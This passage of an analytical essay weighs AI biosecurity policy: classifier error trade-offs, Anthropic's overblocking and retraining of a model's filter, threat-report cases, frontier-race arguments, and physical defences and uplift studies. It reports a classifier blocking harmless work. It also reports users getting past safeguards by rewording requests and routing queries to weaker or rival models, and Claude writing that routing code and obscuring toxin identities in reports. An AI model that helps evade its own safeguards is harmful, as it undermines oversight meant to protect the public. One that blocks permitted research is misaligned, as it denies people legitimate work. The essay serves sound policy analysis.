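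Vetted access relaxes the checks for people the company trusts, as in Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic developed a biology access programme with the US government. Vetting helps because a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask the same question but have quite different employers and publications. It can't rule out that an approved scientist will later decide to do harm.

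### Missed misuse and blocked research

A classifier that rarely misses a dangerous request will usually block many harmless ones, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose users send a model a million biology requests in a week, 100 of which, if answered, would help someone build a weapon. These numbers and the success rates that follow are invented.

A wide filter catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 20% of harmless ones, while a narrow filter catches 95% and wrongly blocks 3%.

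| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 99 | 1 | 199,980 |
| Narrow | 95 | 5 | 29,997 |

The wide filter blocks nearly all harmful requests, but only about one in 2,000 of the requests it blocks is harmful. Switching to the narrow filter would allow about 170,000 more harmless requests and four more harmful ones. The wide filter is therefore better only if missing one harmful request is worse than blocking about 42,500 harmless ones. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, that number would be about 425,000.

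A single harmful answer is unlikely to be enough to cause a pandemic, so this decision is less easy than it may seem. If each attempt were independent, someone who needed five harmful answers would get all of them past the narrow filter about three times in ten million. But the attempts are not independent, because a person who finds a wording that works will use it again. Monitoring is valuable because it gives the company a chance to notice these repeated attempts.

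Anthropic faced a version of this choice with Fable 5. It accepted heavy blocking at launch because refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Constantin reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless work. Anthropic then consulted experts and retrained the classifier, and in August it cut the blocking by about 85%, according to its own tests. People could then ask about their symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions.

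The narrow filter in the example also blocks 85% fewer harmless requests, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't show that its real filter misses more harmful ones. A better filter can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic says its new filter still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how often it misses them. Outsiders can therefore see what users gained from the change, but must rely on the company's assurances about safety.

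### Five cases from September 2026

Anthropic's September threat report shows how the safeguards dealt with real users. In the five biological cases, the company does not claim that the researchers intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. None of them used Fable or Mythos.

The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to work at a military research institute to make chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators then uncovered a platform that secretly gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

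Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform then began sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies, and Claude had written most of the code for this. Claude also helped to edit later material from the chikungunya project, which now emphasised that the changes made the virus lose functions. The classifier worked well on the first request but was much less useful once the researchers described their work differently.

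In the second case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan bird flu research that could adapt the virus to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are much weaker. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The safeguards did not stop the project, but they probably reduced Claude's contribution to it.

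The safeguards did less in the third case, where a customer of another reseller used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about how the family of viruses that includes smallpox disables the body's defences. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though Anthropic says the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Opus 5 also takes over when Fable 5 blocks a virology question, so users who are denied the strongest model can still get substantial help.

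The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher was looking for new painkillers and other medicines, using methods that could also produce paralysing compounds. The other was redesigning toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

Experts disagreed about how alarming these cases were. The virologist Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, collected their reactions. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist at the Institut Pasteur, saw nothing in the cases that required AI, though he thought AI made such work possible for more people. Kristian Andersen called it "just basic research". Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the published details whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme.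 Kevin Esvelt of MIT saw no evidence of an imminent attack but was very worried, because AI is speeding up advanced biology while public trust in health institutions is falling.

Wain-Hobson is suspicious because the researchers hid who they were. Anthropic does not sell to the regions where they worked, so they could not have used Claude openly. That explains some of the secrecy, but not why someone would ask for vague progress reports. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, concluded more firmly in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that companies should give only trusted researchers access to models this capable, because Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons.

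The cases support one argument for staying at the frontier. Anthropic learned about this research only because the researchers wanted to use its models, and it shared what it found with governments and, in the first case, with other affected AI companies. A company that had left the frontier would have had much less to share. The cases can't show, however, how much misuse Anthropic missed.

### Whether the argument has a limit

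A company that builds a dangerous capability because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first can give the same reason for building every later one. Critics can fairly ask whether a company that follows this argument would ever stop.

Anthropic does not copy its rivals in everything. It promises ASL-3 protections whatever they do, and it keeps strict biology safeguards while competitors advertise looser ones. These commitments do limit how it releases a model, but its limits on what it will build are much weaker. If it has neither a clear lead nor confidence that other developers are meeting the stricter standard, Anthropic can go on to more dangerous capabilities, and it judges for itself whether it has either. Its policy would therefore restrain it least in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

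Anthropic's own account of Fable 5 makes the objection harder to answer. The company wrote in August that the model could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. If that is right, Anthropic had gone further than its rivals in this respect. It could still argue that its rivals would soon have caught up, but that prediction needs better evidence than the fact that they are trying.

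A company could answer the objection by naming in advance a capability it would not build even if a rival had it. It could also let outsiders decide whether it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund suggest more modest promises, such as requiring board approval before the company releases any model above a certain level of capability. That would at least make it harder to take each new step without a deliberate decision.

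### Whether the restrictions harm biology for little gain

Other critics think Anthropic is already too cautious. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post for Cremieux by an anonymous biologist, argues that the company has made frightening claims about biology without showing that it understands the subject. The biologist points out that every technology can do harm, and thinks that anyone who wants special restrictions should first show that AI is unusually dangerous. Companies usually build products because customers want them, and few such products have turned out to be dangerous enough for governments to need to restrict them in advance.

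The biologist also argues that intelligence alone isn't enough for fast progress in biology, because scientists have to run slow experiments on living things. Even a brilliant model can't find a perfect drug just by reasoning. Progress is therefore gradual, which should leave time to respond to dangers as they appear. The biologist expects Chinese models to catch up in less than a year, so restrictions may achieve little in any case.

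The post is most persuasive when it criticises Anthropic's evidence. Outsiders can't see the questions in most of the company's biological risk tests or how it grades the answers. The biologist examined a biology test that the company does share and found several apparent mistakes, including a question about a human organ that used data from a mouse. That test measures skill in analysing biological data and has nothing to do with weapons, and the biologist admits to not checking every question. Still, a company that restricts other people's research based on its tests should let qualified outsiders examine them, even if it can't publish them.

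The argument about slow experiments helps the biologist's case less than it seems to. If laboratory work limits attackers, it also limits drug developers, so blocking a model would delay fewer cures. Yet the post says frontier models could save millions of lives. AI may help skilled drug developers far more than it helps attackers, but the post doesn't show this.

Waiting for evidence is also riskier with a contagious disease than with most products. If a new drug harms its first patients, a regulator can withdraw it. An engineered virus might spread before anyone knows where it came from, so the first clear evidence of misuse could be an outbreak.

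The complaint about ordinary questions was largely right, and Anthropic's changes in August dealt with much of it. Professional research is still a problem. Anthropic said when it announced the changes that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because the remaining blocks also covered molecule design. Vetted access should help established laboratories first. Students and small companies may find it harder to prove that they are trustworthy, and scientists in countries where Anthropic does not operate cannot legitimately use its models.

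## The case for building defences, and whether they can keep pace

A company controls only its own products, whether it stops developing dangerous biological capabilities or guards its models carefully. People who would put defences first argue that these capabilities will spread whatever one company does, so effort is best directed at making their spread less harmful.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and who can use them becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and holds back good uses along with bad ones. They therefore want societies to complement these controls with adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

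### Why a dangerous capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains why controls on AI weaken over time. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government can track the most advanced models by watching the few companies that can afford to train them. Keeping a particular ability out of reach is much harder, because once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

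She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Some of this spread has already happened. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites analysts who counted 1,107 AI tools for biology across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Among those 57, 61.5% of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They found no link between a tool's potential for misuse and how hard it was to obtain. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that no company can notice misuse or enforce a safeguard when a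 model runs on its user's own hardware.

The skills that spread this way are mostly digital. Chan and colleagues describe a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, and access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their results. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with a model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Models have improved since the laboratory trial, so its result may not last, but it suggests defending at the physical stage, where AI seems to have helped attackers least.

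Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, calculates how the danger grows as more people learn how to end civilisation. Suppose N people know how, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does is ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) years, or roughly 0.69 / (N × P) when P is small. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median time is 231 years with 3,000 people and 23 years with 30,000. Adding one person to the 3,000 shortens the median time by only 28 days.

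Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, used this formula to argue that one superintelligence would add little to a danger that many people already posed. That argument does not extend to a company's popular model, which could enable thousands of people to pose the danger. The formula also shows the appeal of defences. A measure that made every attempt ten times less likely to succeed would cancel a tenfold rise in the number of people able to try, whichever company caused the rise. Nobody knows the values of N and P, and Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low for P.

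### Speeding up protection and slowing down danger

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, compare it with climate policy, which tries to speed up the development of low-emission technologies. Governments and funders can delay or halt technologies that add to a risk, and speed up defences, safety features, and substitutes that provide a similar benefit with less danger. In biology, a substitute might be a drug-design model trained without data on human viruses.

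Sandbrink and colleagues trace the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The concept is useful only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can also speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are possible in some cases.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of this approach "defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for defences that don't depend on good people being in charge, so he prefers tools that anyone can use to tools that a central authority controls. He doubts that slowing technology can work for ever, because whoever cheats gets ahead. But he grants that efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading have succeeded so far.

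He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Laboratories sequence the virus, and a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it the next day. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Most people do nothing and rely on filtered air. About 60% wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Together, these measures eliminate the virus within two months, though none would have stopped it alone.

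Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who found Anthropic's September cases worrying, published a more detailed plan before ChatGPT was released. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022), he expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would each be able to cause a pandemic. To gain time, he proposed a treaty against the research most likely to identify pandemic viruses, along with liability and insurance for catastrophic accidents. Countries would use that time to build systems that detect outbreaks and prevent infection.

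Toner calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when defenders can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming until the capability is widely available. Better testing can start the buffer earlier, and keeping new models private for a while can extend it. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

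All of these writers leave some room for restraint, so a company that cites them while advancing as fast as it can is following only part of their advice. Bostrom's concept includes holding dangerous technologies back, Esvelt's plan begins with delay, and Toner supports limited, targeted delays. Buterin's original 2023 essay said little about slowing anything down. The criticism he found most compelling was that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build the good things without also slowing the bad ones. In 2025 he proposed legal liability for harm caused by AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

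### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers can screen these orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Screening could stop someone who has a dangerous design but can't make the physical material themselves. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point for this reason.

Esvelt estimated that secure screening by every supplier could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. He is informed but not neutral, because he co-founded a foundation that works on such screening. The estimate also depends on every supplier taking part, but in 2022 the members of an industry group screened orders at considerable expense while competing with suppliers that presumably did not. Screening therefore puts careful suppliers at a financial disadvantage, which is a good reason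 to make it compulsory.

The heads of the AI companies asked for a law on DNA synthesis in the open letter that Amodei signed in June 2026. Semafor reported that Hassabis and Altman also signed, although the three are rivals who have often disagreed in public. They warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions. Their request is sensible, but DNA suppliers and their customers would bear most of the expense, and the law would leave AI companies free to build whatever models they liked.

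Many DNA suppliers already screen orders, so the main delay is in passing and enforcing a law. Screening has largely relied on spotting sequences that resemble known hazards, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design sequences that work similarly but look quite different. To catch these, screeners would need to predict what a sequence does, which is a task for biological AI. Laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own benchtop machines, so a good law would cover those machines as well as suppliers.

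### Watching for outbreaks

Surveillance does not prevent infections by itself, but it lets every other response start sooner. Esvelt recommended that countries sequence sewage every day at their busiest airports, including waste from arriving flights. Laboratories would read all the genetic material in the samples and look for any sequence that was becoming exponentially more common. This could reveal a virus that nobody had thought to test for, including one that spreads widely before people notice they are ill.

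Tests for a particular virus are much more sensitive, but they detect only that virus. After the first discovery, countries could use them to map how far the virus had spread, ideally within days.

The basic technology exists, and a country could begin with a few airports. The work would need steady funding, and other countries would have to share their results, even when those results are embarrassing. AI might help analysts decide which of the many unfamiliar sequences to investigate.

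### Vaccines and drugs

Governments have tended to spend most on medicines. Esvelt notes that more than two-thirds of the money requested under an American pandemic plan was for biomedicine. By 2022 scientists could design a promising vaccine within a day of learning a virus's genome. Testing, approving, making and distributing a vaccine take far longer, so the American plan and a similar one from the G7 set a target of 100 days.

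Even that could be too slow. Scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of COVID in November 2021. A hundred days later, it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe, according to estimates Esvelt cites. He expects a virus released at several airports to spread much faster.

AI can save little time on designing a vaccine against a new virus, since that step already takes about a day. It could help more with research before an outbreak. Toner suggests investing in a universal flu vaccine, antivirals that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly increase production. Developing the vaccine and antivirals is difficult, so a model that found better candidates might save years, although people would still have to test them.

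Esvelt also wants such treatments, but he would not rely on them. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV after decades of work, and a capable attacker might find a way around a treatment whose details are public.

### Respirators and clean air

A good respirator can protect its wearer from an airborne virus that nobody has identified yet. Esvelt would give one to everybody who supplies food, water, power, policing or health care, so that society could keep functioning during a very deadly pandemic. He estimated that these workers make up about a tenth of the US population, or more than 30 million people.

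He had in mind an improved version of an existing device that blows filtered air into a mask. By his rough estimate, someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might encounter 10,000 infectious units, and a filtered respirator in perfect condition would cut that to between one and six. Measles is extremely contagious, so this is a demanding test. Workers would have to be willing to wear the respirator all day, and in 2022 nobody had made a version he considered good enough. Once someone makes one, governments can stockpile it and hand it out as soon as an outbreak begins.

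Clean indoor air protects people without any effort on their part. Airliners change their cabin air more than 20 times an hour while the ventilation is running, which made them safer from COVID than other indoor spaces. Matching this in ordinary buildings is expensive and often noisy. Esvelt prefers ultraviolet light at wavelengths that kill germs but don't appear to get through the outermost layer of human skin and eyes. He says overhead lamps could remove more than 90% of the germs in the air and on surfaces within seconds.

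That speed depends on how much light safety bodies allow. According to Esvelt, every one to two millijoules per square centimetre reduces the germs by about 90%. An American guideline allowed skin 478 millijoules a day, or about one a minute over eight hours, so that reduction would take one to two minutes. A stricter international limit allowed only 23 a day, so the same reduction would take 20 to 40 minutes. To work in seconds, lamps would have to be much brighter than either limit allows for a whole day's exposure. The safety studies were encouraging but few, so lamps that bright would probably need years of further testing.

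AI adds little to respirators, ventilation or lamps, but cleaner air would be useful even without an attack. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the US economy about $300 billion in 2017, so employers might install better air systems to reduce sick leave.

### Whether the defences are fast enough

The offence-defence balance compares how hard it is to cause a given harm with how hard it is to prevent or contain it. In *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Esvelt co-founded, calls biological risks "offense-dominant", meaning that the balance favours the attacker. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and the virus then copies itself, whereas defenders have to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine.

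The balance between attacker and defender depends on the defence, however. An attacker who knows about a vaccine may be able to get around it, but will find it much harder to get around a filter that removes nearly everything from the air. Filters, respirators and lamps also work before scientists have identified the virus.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose each round of infection takes five days, so 20 rounds pass in the 100 days before a vaccine is ready. The table gives the number of new infections in the twentieth round.

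| People infected by each case | Starting from 1 case | Starting from 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 billion | More than everyone alive |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 1.5 | 3,300 | 3.3 million |
| 1.2 | 38 | 38,000 |

The highest figures are unrealistic, because the virus would run out of people to infect. But if each case infects three others, the vaccine arrives after most of the damage is done. If clean air and masks prevent half of those infections, each case infects 1.5 others, and an outbreak that began with one person might still be small enough to contain when the vaccine arrives. An attack that began with 1,000 cases would be much harder to stop, although a vaccine could still protect most people.

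Slowing the virus also makes early detection more valuable. Detecting the outbreak when a round contains 1,000 new infections instead of a million gains about a month if each case infects three others, and about 12 weeks if each infects 1.5.

Defences can therefore plausibly keep pace with an outbreak, but only if the ones that slow transmission are in place before it starts. Keeping pace with AI is harder, because models improve every few months and refitting millions of buildings would take years. Toner admits that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

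Governments may also fail to use the time they have. A commenter on the blog post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that COVID should have led to major investment in air filtering and sewage monitoring, but mostly did not. He thinks the United States is now in a worse position than before COVID, because its health authorities have less public trust and smaller budgets.

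### Which defences need a frontier model

Most of these defences do not depend on having the best AI model. Respirators and clean air need engineers, safety trials, factories and buyers. A screening law needs a legislature to pass it. Sewage monitoring needs laboratories and a reliable budget, although better software would help.

Preventing laboratory accidents also depends mainly on rules and money. Accidents could become more common as AI allows more people to attempt ambitious experiments, some in poorly equipped laboratories. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central register of accidents and near misses, and containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop. It also proposes that insurers, funders and investors consider a laboratory's safety standards, and that laboratories need a safety certificate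 to use the AI models with the riskiest biological abilities.

Advanced biological AI seems most useful for finding treatments that work against many viruses and for recognising dangerous DNA orders that look unfamiliar. A general model like Claude may not be necessary even for these tasks, since a specialised model helped to improve COVID antibodies. A developer could also limit access to an advanced model to its own scientists, if it could protect the model from theft.

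Toner's argument gives another reason to want someone at the frontier. Defenders test the most capable models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. But they need only some developer to have such a model and let qualified people test it. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or deploys, and to offer legal protection to developers that submit their models and fix any problems found. If Anthropic left the frontier, outsiders could still test its rivals' models, as long as the rivals cooperated or the law required them to.

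A company could therefore give up advancing dangerous biological capabilities and still support the defences that matter most early in an outbreak. It would mainly need money. If it gave up only the riskiest biology, it could probably buy many respirators with the revenue from other products, such as a coding assistant.

### The UK lab and what the companies offered

So far AI companies have mostly offered access to their models. In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use frontier AI to help the country detect and respond to biological threats (the St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the government's description). The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them.

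OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and look to provide access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI for biology, will contribute models and expertise.

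A credit lets the lab use a model without paying for it. It probably costs the company less than its face value, since running a model for one more customer usually costs less than the company charges. The credits could save the lab a lot of money if its scientists use AI heavily, but they can't pay for a clinical trial or a stockpile of masks.

The lab will begin with earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, both of which suit an organisation built around AI. Its initial list does not include respirators or indoor air. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the government announced a separate 65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. The article gives the amounts in euros, but its dollar conversion and the government's own text suggest they are pounds. Much of the new money therefore goes to the kind of defence that Esvelt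 thought governments already relied on too much.

Paying in credits also ties a company's defensive work to its models. If Anthropic stopped improving its biology models, the credits would gradually become less useful to the lab than access to a rival's newer models. The same amount in cash would stay useful whatever Anthropic built.

### Giving defenders access first

The companies' offer of trusted access follows the wider principle that people who build defences should get a new capability before anyone else. Anthropic applied this principle to computer security with Mythos. SecureBio calls the result "an ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

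The principle is harder to apply in biology. A programmer who finds a software flaw can write a patch and send it to millions of computers, but a biologist who discovers that people have no immunity to a possible virus may need years to develop a vaccine and persuade them to take it. A head start of a few months could therefore be very useful in computer security but achieve little in biology.

SecureBio suggests a stricter rule for biology that would deny unverified users advanced capabilities by default. A national standard would replace the different rules companies now set for themselves. If Toner is right that any fixed capability becomes cheaper and more widely available, the rule would only delay access. The delay could still be worthwhile if governments used it to prepare.

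Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. Buterin distrusts central authority, pointing out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID spreads through the air, and he dislikes the secrecy that protects much biotechnology from public scrutiny. An official title doesn't prove that someone is a defender. In one of Anthropic's September cases, the applicants wanted to do ambiguous virus research at a military institute. Giving defenders access first may still be better than giving everyone access at once, but the people who approve the users also need some outside scrutiny.

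### Whether AI makes the danger worse first

Some people argue that the world needs superintelligent AI quickly because it could protect everyone from engineered diseases. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* rejects this argument. Even if every AI model refused to help with weapons, AI would still speed up biology as a whole, and nobody could advance the science without also uncovering knowledge that would help an attacker. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, society has much less time to notice each danger and respond.

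The post argues that the offence-defence balance is irrelevant to a disease that could kill everyone, which it says nobody can make today. Once scientific knowledge has advanced far enough, the chance of such a disease rises above zero however good the defences are. This is correct, but a society with clean air and plenty of respirators would still be much better off than one without them. The balance also matters a great deal for the smaller attacks that the post leaves aside.

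A commenter replies that developers can steer AI as well as speed it up. They could train it on data that helps with monitoring and defence, and governments could use it to spot early signs of a weapons project. He accepts that this would only gain time, though perhaps a lot of it. Another commenter suspects that many people who raise the biological danger mainly want to stop AI for other reasons. Some of them may, but their motives don't affect whether faster science shortens the time available for defence.

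This objection is much stronger against a company that advances general biology and hopes its models will eventually produce defences than against one that spends money on respirators, because better respirators do almost nothing to help an attacker.

### Whether protection makes a later disaster worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures could increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber, certain to fall, who is four feet up and asks for chalk. The chalk would not prevent the fall but would help her climb higher first, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

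They then apply this to AI, assuming that a serious failure will happen eventually and will be worse the more powerful AI is by then. Safety measures postpone the failure while AI grows more powerful. If people shouldn't do things they expect will make the world worse, it follows that they shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers know this sounds absurd and offer it as a puzzle about which assumption to give up.

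They make an exception for ordinary measures that reduce harm, unless those measures encourage faster development of more powerful AI. If an AI system were about to infect someone with a deadly virus, for example, they would be happy for doctors to develop an antiviral. Most biological defences fall within this exception. A respirator limits the harm from an attack and probably does little to speed up AI development. The argument is a bigger problem for classifiers and other model safeguards, because a company may release a more powerful model once it has them.

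The philosophers still doubt that such measures could deal with the worst cases. The damage from a very powerful system could be far harder to undo than to cause, and by postponing a disaster, protection may allow AI to become more dangerous before one occurs. In biology, good defences might stop a small outbreak that would have frightened governments into acting. But the American response to COVID suggests that governments may not learn to prepare even after a terrible pandemic. Letting people die in a preventable outbreak so that governments learn from it would be cruel and unreliable.

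The exception for ordinary measures would no longer apply if companies treated defences as permission to advance. Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic, said the UK lab would "contribute to the safe deployment of AI across industry and society", according to Reid. Clifford has supported defensive technology for some time, calling it "one of the most important ideas in the world today", and Entrepreneur First, which he co-founded, started a programme for companies that develop it, as 80,000 Hours reported. There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but if officials allow riskier models because of the lab before it has produced anything, the lab could increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

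A company could avoid this by naming the defences that must be working before it releases a more capable biology model. For example, it could wait until the United States requires DNA screening and governments have stored enough respirators for their essential workers. Outsiders could check both conditions far more easily than a company's estimate of how dangerous its own model is.

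## How much later the capability would arrive if one organisation stopped

A company that holds back a biology model until governments have stored enough respirators achieves little if a rival releases an equally good model the following week, but it could save a great many lives if the rival needs two more years. The case for stopping therefore depends on how much later the capability would arrive, and on how well the next developer would guard its model. People who argue that someone else would build the capability anyway are usually right that someone eventually would, but they tend to overlook the length of the delay.

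Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if an organisation acts and what would have happened if it had not. For a company at the frontier, that difference is in when a capability arrives and how well it is safeguarded. Stopping can delay the capability but weaken the safeguards. For example, a company that stops might delay a capability by six months but leave a careless rival to set the standard for safeguards for years.

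### Adding up the effect of staying

To weigh the two together, one can add up how staying at the frontier changes the chance of a catastrophe:

*change in risk = own model + hurried rivals − better safeguards − defensive work*

"Own model" is the danger from the company's model before the next developer catches up. "Hurried rivals" is the danger from rivals who catch up sooner because the company went ahead. The total is the sum of these two, minus the danger the company removes by getting rivals to improve their safeguards, and minus the value of any defensive work that only a leader can do. A total above zero means the world would be safer if the company stopped.

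The figures in this example are invented. A well-guarded model carries a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a rival's weakly guarded model carries 1%. The company has a four-month lead, so its model adds 0.2% × 4/12, or about 0.07%. It also brings the rival's model forward by two months, which adds 1% × 2/12, or about 0.17%. The example sets the value of defensive work at zero, because most biological defences do not need a frontier model.

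The result then depends on how much the company improves its rival's safeguards. In the table, a company with strong influence cuts the rival's risk by 0.2 percentage points for two years, and one with weak influence cuts it by 0.1 points for one year. The totals use unrounded figures.

| | Strong influence | Weak influence |
|---|---|---|
| Own model | +0.07% | +0.07% |
| Hurried rivals | +0.17% | +0.17% |
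| Better safeguards | −0.40% | −0.10% |
| Defensive work | 0 | 0 |
| Change in risk from staying | −0.17% | +0.13% |
| Safer choice | Staying | Stopping |

Stopping delays the capability by six months in both cases, but the delay is worth having in only one. Four of those months are the company's lead, and the other two are how much sooner the rival would have got there if the company had continued.

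Modest changes in how much the company speeds up its rival can reverse either result. If its influence is weak, staying becomes the safer choice when it speeds the rival up by less than 12 days. If its influence is strong, staying remains safer until it speeds the rival up by more than four months. A company that believes it inspires its rivals without speeding them up will conclude that it should stay, and a critic who believes the opposite will conclude that the company should stop, even if they agree about the biology.

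The example also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. A new kind of weapon could kill far more people than a known one, so a fuller calculation would multiply the chance of each catastrophe by the number of deaths expected from it.

### How much a model helps a beginner

Nobody has measured the yearly risk from any model, but researchers have measured uplift, which is one factor in it. Suppose *n* people attempt an attack each year, each would succeed without AI with probability *p*, and a model multiplies that probability by *u*. The model then adds *n × p × (u − 1)* successful attacks a year on average. If attackers without AI had a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, a model that made success 1.4 times as likely would add 0.02 percentage points, and one that made it five times as likely would add 0.2. A model could also raise *n* by encouraging people who would not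 otherwise have tried.

The best evidence on uplift in a real laboratory comes from the 153-person trial that Chan and colleagues describe. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave a random half of them AI models as well as internet access. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

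Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which 69% of the people with models managed, compared with 55% of the others. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also got further through almost every stage of the work, even when they didn't finish.

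When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. An attack requires many steps, and if a model made success at each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely, the whole project would be about five times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of this compounding, since the estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.3, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

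The trial could easily have missed a large effect. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some causes of the poor results may be temporary. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Beginners may get better at using AI, and the models have certainly improved since. But the participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or link the tasks into one project.

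The result still surprised people. In reflections published by METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors wrote that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would finish, but about 5% did. They had also predicted that 12% of the internet group would finish, so they overestimated beginners in general as well as the help from AI.

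### Why computer tasks give a different picture

Beginners gain much more from AI when they can do the work on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Chan and colleagues cite a fourfold gain in accuracy from this study, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so the beginners still got most answers wrong.

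On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, beginners scored 28% with AI models and 5% without them. Expert virologists without AI scored 22%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so beginners with models may not outperform experts who have more time.

In one virology design task, the models made no clear difference, and the internet group scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key paper, which left less for a model to find. The team also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is weak evidence. If their explanation is right, some of the uplift comes from models finding and explaining published work, which a patient person could eventually do alone.

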